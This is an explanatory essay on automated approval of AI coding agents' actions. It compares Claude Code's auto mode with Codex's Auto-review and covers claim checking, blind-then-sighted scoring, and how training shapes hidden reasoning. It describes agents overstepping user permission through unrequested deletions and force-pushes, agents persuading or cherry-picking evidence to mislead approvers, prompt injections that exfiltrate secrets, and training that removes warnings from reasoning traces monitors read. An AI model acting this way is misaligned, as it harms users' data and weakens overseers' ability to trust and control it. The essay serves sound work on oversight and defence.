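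## Hiding the agent's text from the approver

A designer who worries that the agent's text will sway the approver can keep that text from the approver. In blind approval, the approver judges a proposed action without reading what the agent has written about it. A program puts together the approver's input from the record of the session, and it can leave out any of these:

- the reasoning trace
- messages, which the agent addresses to the user as it works
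- descriptions that the agent attaches to a tool call, which is its structured request to run a command, edit a file or fetch a page
- tool outputs, meaning whatever earlier tool calls returned, such as a directory listing or the text of a web page

Tool outputs differ from the rest because the agent doesn't write them. In the disk-space case, removing messages and descriptions removes the agent's note, but removing tool outputs as well also removes the directory listing, which is the best evidence of whether the note is true.

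### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated approver, which Anthropic calls a classifier, receives none of the four and judges only from the user's messages and the bare tool calls. The agent doesn't need the classifier's approval to read or search files, or to edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

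Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes tool outputs mainly to protect against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the agent will read. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's stored passwords to a web address. The instruction can't influence a classifier that never reads the file, and the classifier can still detect that the user never asked to send passwords anywhere.

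Without tool outputs, the classifier has little information about the state of the server. It relies instead on what the user has authorized, and it is instructed to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In the disk-space case, it would see the user's request and the commands to list and delete the directory, but not the listing itself. It could therefore detect that the user never named this directory, but not whether the directory held caches or customers' uploads.

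Without the missing outputs, the classifier also can't tell where the agent got its information. Suppose an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" on a computing cluster, and the user never mentioned that name. The agent may have found it by querying the cluster or may have made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection. The risk is real, since Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that, when a user said "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A message saying "abc123 is the only job under your account" would show that the agent had the right job if it were true, but the classifier couldn't check it without seeing the query's result.

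Some of the agent's text can still reach the classifier. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script, including any comments in it. An agent can also delegate part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's session, the delegating agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so whatever that agent asked for looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the delegation itself, while the classifier can still tell that it was the agent's own choice.

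### Error rates without the agent's text

The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model rereads the input and reasons before deciding. Anthropic used 10,000 tool calls from its own employees to measure the share of harmless actions the classifier blocked. To measure the share of dangerous actions it missed, Anthropic used 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had allowed, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

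| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only overturn blocks, so it was bound to make the classifier more lenient, but it also seems to have made it better at telling harmless actions from overeager ones. Discriminability ($d'$), calculated from the rates for the two kinds of action, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. The approver gained this by thinking longer about the same input, without any explanation from the agent. Similarly, the model raters in Zhu and colleagues' study gained as much from being able to reason as from a justification. The calculation is rough because the harmless and dangerous actions came from different samples and there were only 52 cases. A 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

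At these rates, a persuasive note could improve little. If the agent's notes only made the classifier more lenient, it might block fewer than 0.4% of harmless actions, but its miss rate would rise above 17%. The notes would be worth showing only if they reduced the misses. Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved the user's consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. An agent arguing for the force-push would probably cite the same remark. A reasoning trace in which the agent wondered whether the user really meant that would be more useful, but the agent has no reason to include such doubts in a note meant to win approval.

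### Anthropic's comparison of inputs

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs to what the classifier reads, but the classifier then performed worse on the overeager cases. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the decision.

Anthropic added both kinds of text together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's messages. Long tool outputs may have distracted the classifier while the messages did no harm, or the messages may have done enough harm to outweigh a benefit from the outputs. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing the classifier with neither kind of text, with messages only, with outputs only and with both.

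The test also can't distinguish a change in leniency from a change in the ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The classifier should have blocked all 52 overeager actions, so an approver that had only become more lenient, like most of Cai and colleagues' judges, would do worse on them. Anthropic doesn't report whether the classifier also blocked fewer harmless actions when it had the longer input.

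A classifier that read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions. But it blocked actions that users had explicitly asked for, so Anthropic put the user's messages back. Those messages also make the approver more lenient, but they should, because a user's request is part of what makes an action acceptable, while an agent's statement that the user made the request is only a claim.

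### OpenAI's choice for Codex

OpenAI hides less from the approver in Codex. The agent normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to do something outside those limits, a separate model reviews the request. According to OpenAI, this reviewer typically sees the user's messages and the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

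The reviewer also gets the agent's argument for the particular command. *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, Cunningham's March 2026 change to Codex's open-source code, keeps this written justification in the structured description of the action. Requests to run shell commands have a field for the justification, but requests to edit files or reach a network address do not. The change also stops the program from repeating the justification as the explanation for a retry. When a command fails and the agent tries again with wider permissions, the reviewer gets the actual reason for the failure reported by the sandbox or network.

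| Kind of text | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Shown | Shown |
| Proposed command | Shown | Shown |
| Agent's messages | Hidden | Shown |
| Agent's description of or justification for the command | Hidden | Shown, as of March 2026 |
| Tool outputs | Hidden | Shown |
| Reasoning trace | Hidden | Hidden |

The Codex reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. In Cursor, another coding tool, the approver can open and search the user's files. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that whether a command such as "python script.py" is safe can depend on what the file contains. An approver that can read the script doesn't need the agent's account of it.

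Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how Auto-review works inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a separate sample of requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. When the team included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate for injections fell to 90.2%, mainly, they say, because the reviewer didn't rate the missed cases as serious enough. Testers who tried to fool the reviewer sometimes succeeded.

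The gap between the 9.7% of overeager actions that Codex's reviewer missed and the 17% that Claude Code's classifier missed is not good evidence that reading the agent's text helps. OpenAI's cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions. The harmless actions also differed, since Codex's reviewer judges only requests to leave the sandbox. The two systems use different models and instructions too. A test of Codex's reviewer with the agent's messages and justifications removed would be a much better guide, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report one.

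A direct comparison of the two products has similar problems. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with Auto-review. But without an approver, the success rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference came from the agents. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was about two thirds lower with Auto-review, whereas auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

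Both companies have kept changing their systems. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published those results in August 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results. By then, Anthropic was also giving its classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November change that reserves space in the Codex reviewer's input for certain tool results, so OpenAI is still developing a reviewer that reads them.

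### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic also compared its classifier with human approvers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused.

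Testers became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not depend on session length.

The study shows that an approver can catch most blatantly dangerous commands without reading the agent's reasons, and that people clicking through prompts often miss them. It provides little evidence on whether reasons help, because Anthropic didn't vary them. The people and the classifier differed in almost every other way, including how much their attention had declined after 50 prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad approval couldn't harm them, and they might have read more carefully on their own machines.

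The figures cover only dangerous commands, so an approver that refused everything would have caught them all. Data from ordinary use suggest that the classifier isn't simply stricter than people. Users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, while the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the earlier test. Combined with the study's rates, these give a discriminability of roughly 0.8 for people and 3.9 for the classifier, although the numbers come from different people, commands and possibly versions of the classifier.

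Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change to the default that it announced in the same article. It also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

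Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan sets out in prose what the agent intends to do. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but not that the explanations help them tell good plans from bad ones. Plans also come up less often and leave more to disagree about, and a user may reject a perfectly safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way.

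### Hiding text during training

The designer of an approval gate only has to filter what the approver reads, but in training, the agent's hidden text can change even if nobody scores it.

OpenAI hid the reasoning trace from the reward model in deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The reward model scored only the answer, so a trace that merely looked good earned the agent no extra reward. Developers can still score traces by mistake, as OpenAI did in an incident discussed in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had little effect on how well monitors could use the traces. The review mostly agrees, estimating that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the added concern.

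Even a score that ignores the trace affects it, because the trace influences what the agent does next. Suppose the agent writes a trace $z$ and then takes an action $a$, and the approver scores only the action. A standard method of reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's network in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s,z)\big]$$

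Here $\nabla\log\pi(z\mid s)$ is the adjustment that would make the trace more likely in situation $s$, and $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s,z)$ is the one that would make the action more likely after that trace. The reward $r(s,a)$ multiplies both, so traces that tend to come before high-scoring actions become more common, even though the approver never reads them.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at the disk-space task, and the directory actually holds customers' uploads. In 50 attempts the trace mentions the uploads, and the agent deletes the directory in only 5 of them. In the other 50 the trace doesn't mention the uploads, and the agent deletes the directory in 45. An approver who sees only commands wrongly gives all 50 deletions a high score, though only 5 of them have a trace that mentions the uploads. If training simply made the agent imitate its high-scoring attempts, the share of traces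 that mention the uploads would fall from 50% to 10%. Someone who later read the traces to look for dangerous deletions would find this warning much less often.

Shapira and colleagues' result implies the same, since it doesn't require the scorer to see the feature that goes along with high scores. The effect can also be helpful. If the approver had correctly scored the deletion low, training would have favoured traces that mention the uploads. Rewards for good results teach a model to reason well in the same way, so a designer who shielded the trace from this effect entirely would lose that benefit.

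Training can also affect hidden text because the same network usually writes both the trace and the text that the approver scores. If training teaches the network to sound reassuring in the scored text, it may start to sound reassuring in the trace too. Using separate networks would prevent this, but rewards for the action could still shape the trace if they also trained the network that wrote it.

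A justification that nobody scores is easier to protect than a trace, because the agent can write it after settling on the action. If the approver scores only the deletion, a candid note and a reassuring one earn the same reward for the same deletion, so the score doesn't favor either. This holds under MONA, which doesn't count later rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards for later steps may still shape the note, because it stays in the agent's record of the session and can affect those steps. In both cases, habits that the network learns elsewhere can carry over to the note.

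## Checking the agent's claims and passing on only the evidence

Withholding the agent's note from the approver also withholds any true information in it. A designer could instead treat the note as a list of claims to check. A separate checker, which may be a program, a model or both, finds out which claims are true and gives the approver its findings without the agent's argument.

### The procedure

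The checker works through five steps:

1. Split the note into separate claims, so that a true one can't carry a false one along with it.
2. Classify each claim as a fact, a permission, a forecast or a value judgement.
3. Check the facts and permissions against a source that the agent doesn't control.
4. Give the approver the claims that survive, in plain wording and with the evidence, and leave out the rest of the note.
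5. Either count an unsupported claim against the action or ignore it.

The checker has to tell facts from permissions because they need different sources. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models withdraw an action when one of its premises fails, makes the same distinction. It also tracks where each premise came from, so a copy of a statement fails when the original does, and a subagent's permission lapses when the agent that passed it on loses its own. A checker should likewise treat a README file and a comment copied from it as one source.

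A check can show a claim true, show it false or leave it open. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) defines these results with sets. Let $\sigma$ be all the states of the system that could have produced what the checker observed, and $\varphi$ all the states in which the claim is true. Then

$$\sigma\subseteq\varphi:\ \text{shown true}\qquad \sigma\cap\varphi=\varnothing:\ \text{shown false}\qquad \text{otherwise: open}$$

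Suppose the agent writes that a directory of 4,000 files holds only caches. If the checker lists every file and finds that the build script recreates them all, the evidence proves the claim. If the checker finds a single customer upload, the claim is false. If the checker has looked at only 50 files and found caches, the claim could still be true or false.

Evidence also has to be about the specific thing the agent wants to act on. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to refund a charge. The amount of a different charge can't support the refund, even if the two amounts match. Likewise, a script that recreates one cache directory isn't evidence about another directory with a similar name.

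The agent also should not be able to write the evidence, because it could create a file that describes the directory as a cache and then cite that file. Similarly, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode ignores auto-mode settings in the project's own settings files, because a downloaded repository or a build step could use them to add rules in its own favour.

When the state of the system conflicts with what anyone says about it, the state should take precedence. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates programs to verify agents' work, follows this rule. If a comparison of the system before and after a task shows that the agent missed a requirement, nothing in the dialogue can overturn that finding. If the evidence can't show whether the agent met a requirement, the verifier skips that requirement rather than inventing a test. A step-level approver sees only the state before the action,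 so it will have to leave more claims undecided.

*Gamma* (2026) applies a similar procedure to a robot that manipulates objects. Models make claims, for instance that a movement is complete, and a verifier compares each one with the camera images. The verifier can admit, correct or reject a claim. It can also defer a claim, which then has no effect until a later check settles it. In one case a model reported a clockwise stroke, but the verifier found the ink bulging counterclockwise at 61 of 65 points.

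The last step is a choice about incentives. Suppose the checker wrongly passes a false claim with probability $q$, a claim that passes raises the approver's score by $b$, and a claim that the checker finds false lowers it by $k$. Adding a false claim then changes the score on average by

$$qb-(1-q)k$$

If the approver ignores false claims, the penalty $k$ is zero and the agent gains on average by making them. With $q=0.1$ and $b=3$, any penalty above one third means the agent loses on average. But training can raise $q$, the chance that a false claim succeeds, as it did with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector.

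Penalizing open claims would discourage an honest agent from mentioning anything the checker can't confirm, so it seems better to judge the action as if the agent had never made the claim. That can still mean refusing the action. For example, if a deletion is acceptable only when the directory holds nothing but caches, and nobody has shown that it does, the approver should refuse it regardless of what the agent wrote.

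### The disk-space note after checking

Suppose the user's only message was "please free some space on this server". The table shows what the checker might find and pass on.

| Agent's claim | Kind | What the checker finds | What the approver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directory holds only regenerable caches | Fact | The build script recreates all 4,000 files | The claim, the file list and the script |
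| The user has agreed | Permission | The user never mentioned this directory | The user's message, word for word |
| No service will fail | Forecast | No running program has a file open there, which doesn't settle the matter | The finding about open files |
| The space is worth it | Value judgement | Deletion frees 180 GB, and the last rebuild took 25 minutes | The two figures |

Only the claim about caches passes the check as the agent wrote it. The claim about permission fails because, under the rule in Anthropic's documentation, a general request doesn't count as explicit consent.

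The approver can now ask the user about this particular directory. OpenAI's Codex already ties a user's answer to a particular action. When a user overrides one of Auto-review's refusals, the override applies only to one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still examines the retry.

The approver no longer has the agent's assurance that the deletion is safe and worthwhile, but it now knows the directory's size, the rebuild time and whether any program is using the files, none of which the agent had mentioned.

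### People who saw evidence without the argument

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people judge better when they see the evidence alone. The researchers recruited people online to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave its verdicts. The researchers varied which of these parts the raters saw across ten conditions, with about 72 raters in each and nobody in more than one.

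The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant judged 60.5% of them correctly. The table gives the raters' accuracy in six of the conditions.

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (not a significant change) |
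| All of that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| All of that, plus the assistant's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | No significant change | No significant change |

The assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the assistant was right but misled them when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Search results with selected evidence were the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Raters were warned that the material might be misleading, but evidently still relied on it too much.

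The harm seems to come from showing raters a verdict together with support for it. When raters saw only the overall verdict, or no verdict at all, their accuracy on cases the assistant got wrong was not significantly lower than without help.

Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the assistant was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate, so the figures don't separate discriminability from leniency. Also, the assistant chose the quotations, but its job was to find out the truth, so it had no reason to choose ones that would get a sentence accepted. The study therefore better supports giving overseers evidence that a neutral checker gathers than evidence that the agent selects.

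In a later round with more practised raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing raters the full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice could replace the assistant's help because these raters could search the web themselves, but an approver who can't open the directory can't make up for missing evidence that way.

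*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found less danger in explanations. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the study. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict and degree of certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the system's uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

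The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Warren and colleagues showed every participant the verdict, so their experiment tests the effect of adding an explanation to a verdict and evidence. Jain and colleagues compared the assistant's full output with no help at all. An approver who would otherwise see only evidence might still do worse if also shown a verdict and an argument.

Warren and colleagues also found that explanations reduced checking. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55–57% of those with one. If an agent's note similarly leads an approver to skip the directory listing, passing on both may not be enough.

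In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation but no separate evidence. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The explanations did no measurable harm, but they did little to help people catch wrong answers.

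### Facts that the system supplies

By August 2026, Anthropic had adopted part of this approach in auto mode. The classifier still doesn't read the agent's prose, but the system now gives it certain facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a repository, the classifier is given the git status, which lists those changes. Before a push, which uploads code, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a push that is routine for one destination can be a leak for another. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when it lacked context about the user's environment.

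Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found actions that the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, including repository visibility, git state and rules for handling data. Apollo retested it on cases that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the cases that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across these cases and the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

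Apollo designed these cases to expose failures, so the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic also added facts and rules at the same time, and doesn't report whether the new version blocks harmless actions more often, so some of the improvement may come from the new version being stricter. Still, the retest suggests that Anthropic did more than fix the particular cases it had seen.

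Even information supplied by the system can be partly a guess. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or something else the classifier can read, indicate that it is public. If the agent runs a command to check, the classifier receives the command but not its output. Users can describe their environment in the settings, and Claude Code can draft that description. If a user accepts the draft without reading it, the agent has written part of the information the classifier uses to judge its actions.

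### Limits of checking

An agent can mislead an approver even when all its claims pass the check. Suppose the directory holds 3,988 cache files and 12 customer uploads, and the agent writes only that the build script recreates the cache files. The checker confirms this, and the approver receives good evidence for the claim but isn't told about the uploads. Warren and colleagues warn that people may find such cherry-picking harder to notice when documents are long or complex.

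Splitting the note into claims doesn't solve this problem. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini divide questions into parts and gave people the parts on which it was unsure. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions, but did not raise it on three sets about detecting deception. The samples were small, with 122 questions across eight sets. In the deception sets, the parts covered the topics of the conversations, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, a checker could verify every sentence of a note without looking at what else is in the directory.

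The best reply is to also look for evidence against the action. The system in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to refute each action that would change something, and runs the action only if the attempt fails. In the disk-space case, it could search for files that the build script doesn't recreate, and would find the 12 uploads.

Designers can also decide in advance which facts each kind of action requires, as Anthropic does with git status, so that the agent doesn't choose them. According to the theory of verifiable disclosure, an approver has reason to be suspicious of a partial listing if it knows the agent could have provided a full one. A checker can still miss a kind of harm that nobody thought to look for.

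Forecasts are harder to check, because nothing the overseer checks beforehand can confirm that every service will keep running. A check for open files, for example, would probably miss a service that reads the directory once a month. Sometimes the agent can take a reversible action instead, such as moving the directory to another disk for a month before deleting it, so that the owner can put the files back if a service fails. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* also allows an agent to act on an unresolved claim if it discloses the doubt while the action can still be undone. A designer can also record the forecast and score its accuracy later, separately from the approval.

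If the checker is a model that reads the agent's note, the agent can try to persuade it instead of the approver, and may succeed. The evidence can also contain persuasive text, such as a prompt injection in a log or file name.

Dividing the work reduces both risks. One model reads the note and may output only claims in a fixed form, such as "script Y recreates every file in directory X". An ordinary program then tests each claim and reports a number or a yes or no. The agent might still fool the model, causing the program to check the wrong claim or miss one, but the agent's argument wouldn't reach the approver.

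This arrangement doesn't work well for permissions, because someone has to interpret what the user meant. Anthropic found no change to its classifier's instructions that fixed misreadings of consent without doing more harm than good. When consent is unclear, the approver can ask the user.

Checking also takes time and computing power. Jain and colleagues' assistant ran 50 times on each sentence to determine its verdict and confidence. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that a check is worth doing only when it could change what the agent does next. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark for agents that use tools, a method based on this rule used 33.9% fewer resources for checking than a fixed policy and let as many safe actions go ahead.

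In the earlier example, where 80 of 100 deletions gain 1 unit each and the other 20 lose 10 each, a perfect check is worth running if it uses up less than 0.8 units per request. If 99% of the deletions were good, approving them all would already yield 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 units per request, and a perfect check would add only 0.10.

If the user has forbidden deletions, the approver will refuse one no matter what the directory contains, so listing the files is useless. The checker should therefore read the user's messages first, since this takes little effort and can make the other checks unnecessary.

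## Reasons written by someone other than the agent

A checker can confirm that a build script recreates every file in a directory, but the approver still has to decide whether deleting the directory is a good idea. Reasons help with that decision, and they don't have to come from the agent. An independent rationale is a set of reasons for or against an action, written by someone other than the agent proposing it. It can take three forms:

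- The approver works out its own view before reading anyone else's.
- A separate model explains the action after looking only at the action and the environment.
- Another party, often called a critic, writes the case against the action.

The rationale's independence depends on its writer's inputs, reward and training. A model that reads the agent's note before explaining the deletion may just repeat its claim about caches, so the model should get the command, the user's messages and access to the server instead. A model rewarded whenever the approver says yes has the same reason as the agent to oversell the action. A critic rewarded for every refusal will learn to invent dangers, so designers might reward it only for objections that hold up when someone checks them. If the same network writes both the agent's notes and the rationale, the agent's habits may carry over. This applies even to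 a fresh copy of the agent, which can have separate inputs and a separate reward but not separate training.

### Approval from the approver's own foresight

MONA relies on the approver for foresight. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety, and the three safest use only prediction.

| Source of the foresight | In the disk-space case | Plans it can reward | Main weakness |
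|---|---|---|---|
| The approver imagines finishing the task itself | Would this deletion help me free the space? | Plans the approver could carry out | Gives up most of what a more skilled agent could add |
| The approver estimates the action's value, assuming the agent continues | Does this deletion help the agent finish the cleanup? | Plans the approver can follow but might not devise | The approver may misjudge the plan |
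| The approver asks a stronger predictor | What do server specialists expect to happen? | Plans only the predictor understands | The predictor may have other aims |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that estimating the action's value will often be the right choice, because judging a plan is easier than devising one and carrying it out. They constructed approval this way in their main experiments.

Asking a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, brings back the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a delegate to serve the interests of whoever hired it. In the loan experiment, market traders might notice that the tone of a summary reveals the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high reward but not mention that the designer never wanted the agent to earn it that way. The approver would then reward the hack without understanding it.

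The other three ways use results from a simulator or the real environment, and they give up more of MONA's protection. Even if the approver plays out the rest of the task itself, the agent can gain by nudging the approver into unknowingly completing a hack. In the last way, the approver watches the real outcome and calculates the reward from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

An approver that relies on its own foresight can also be safe but nearly useless. Heath trained classifiers to supply the approval in Camera Dropbox. With the best version, the agent showed no reward hacking but played as intended only 11.9% of the time, far less than with ideal approval. Heath suggests that the classifiers' errors may have suppressed both good and bad behaviour.

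### Scoring an action before and after reading the note

An approver can form its own view and still learn from the agent's note. In a blind-then-sighted protocol, it works in this order:

1. The approver sees the action and the evidence, but not the note, and records a score and its confidence.
2. The program locks that score and reveals the note.
3. The approver records a second score and says which statement, if any, changed its mind.
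4. The program logs both scores, and an auditor later finds out which actions in a sample were good.

Forensic examiners have a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes how the examiner analyses a fingerprint from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's, then documents any change made after seeing it. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because it had mistakenly identified a man named Mayfield. Investigators found that circular reasoning had played a role in that error. Researchers who study advice also compare a first judgement with a final one, a design that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system.

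Suppose two agents each propose 100 deletions, 80 good and 20 bad. Without notes, the approver accepts 60 of the good deletions and 8 of the bad ones from each agent. The table shows how these counts change after the approver reads the notes (all the numbers are invented).

| | Agent A's notes | Agent B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good deletions refused, then approved | 5 | 12 |
| Good deletions approved, then refused | 1 | 0 |
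| Bad deletions approved, then refused | 4 | 0 |
| Bad deletions refused, then approved | 1 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (72 before) | 79 | 79 |
| Discriminability $d'$ (0.93 before) | 1.52 | 0.90 |
| Value to the owner (−20 before) | 14 | −58 |

Both sets of notes raised the number of correct decisions by seven. Agent A's notes led the approver to change some refusals to approvals and some approvals to refusals, usually correctly, while Agent B's notes only changed refusals to approvals. If a good deletion scores 1 and a bad one scores −10, Agent A's notes turned a net loss into a net gain, and Agent B's nearly tripled the loss.

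*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that agreed with their first decision. A log of yes-or-no decisions would therefore miss any effect of a reassuring note on a deletion that the approver had already accepted. In such a log, one agent's notes might also seem more persuasive only because the approver was less sure about that agent's proposals. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI system adopted its answer in 81.8% of cases when they were least confident in their own, and in 35.9% when they were most confident.

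In approval training, the blind score should be the reward, because the note can't affect it. Using the rise from the blind score to the sighted one would reward persuasion, even though it might seem to encourage useful notes. In the example, Agent B would be rewarded for 17 extra approvals and Agent A for only one.

Before the blind score, the designer can show the approver facts that a checker has confirmed. At an approval gate, the sighted decision can determine whether the action runs, as long as audits show changes like those for Agent A. Reading many notes may influence a person's later blind scores, so it is safer to have different people give the two scores.

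### Whether deciding first helps

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to make people think before accepting advice, an approach they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestions at once. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

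When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it in 64% of cases and found the right ingredient in 8%. Under cognitive forcing, people followed it in 48% of cases and found the right ingredient in 27%. People without any AI found it in 49%, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the study gives no evidence that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

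Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan and draft for writing tasks. People who got questions about the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who got "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, people who got the assumption questions gave less accurate feedback than people who got none.

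Everyone in that study had seen the plan before giving a first rating, so it tests revised judgments more than independent ones. In Xu and colleagues' study, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers came closer to judging independently. They didn't show the over-reliance found in people who saw the model's two most likely answers.

Two judgements can also stay separate to the end. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a rule in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. If each person is right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_{AI}$, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

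$$p_H\,p_{AI}+p_H^2(1-p_{AI})+p_H(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}$$

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. With $p_H=0.7$ and $p_{AI}=0.8$, the total is 0.826, which is higher than either probability alone.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to answers from ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. At an approval gate, a person and a model could each judge the deletion without seeing the note. The model shouldn't be the agent that proposed the deletion, because that agent would always vote yes.

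### Showing the case against an action

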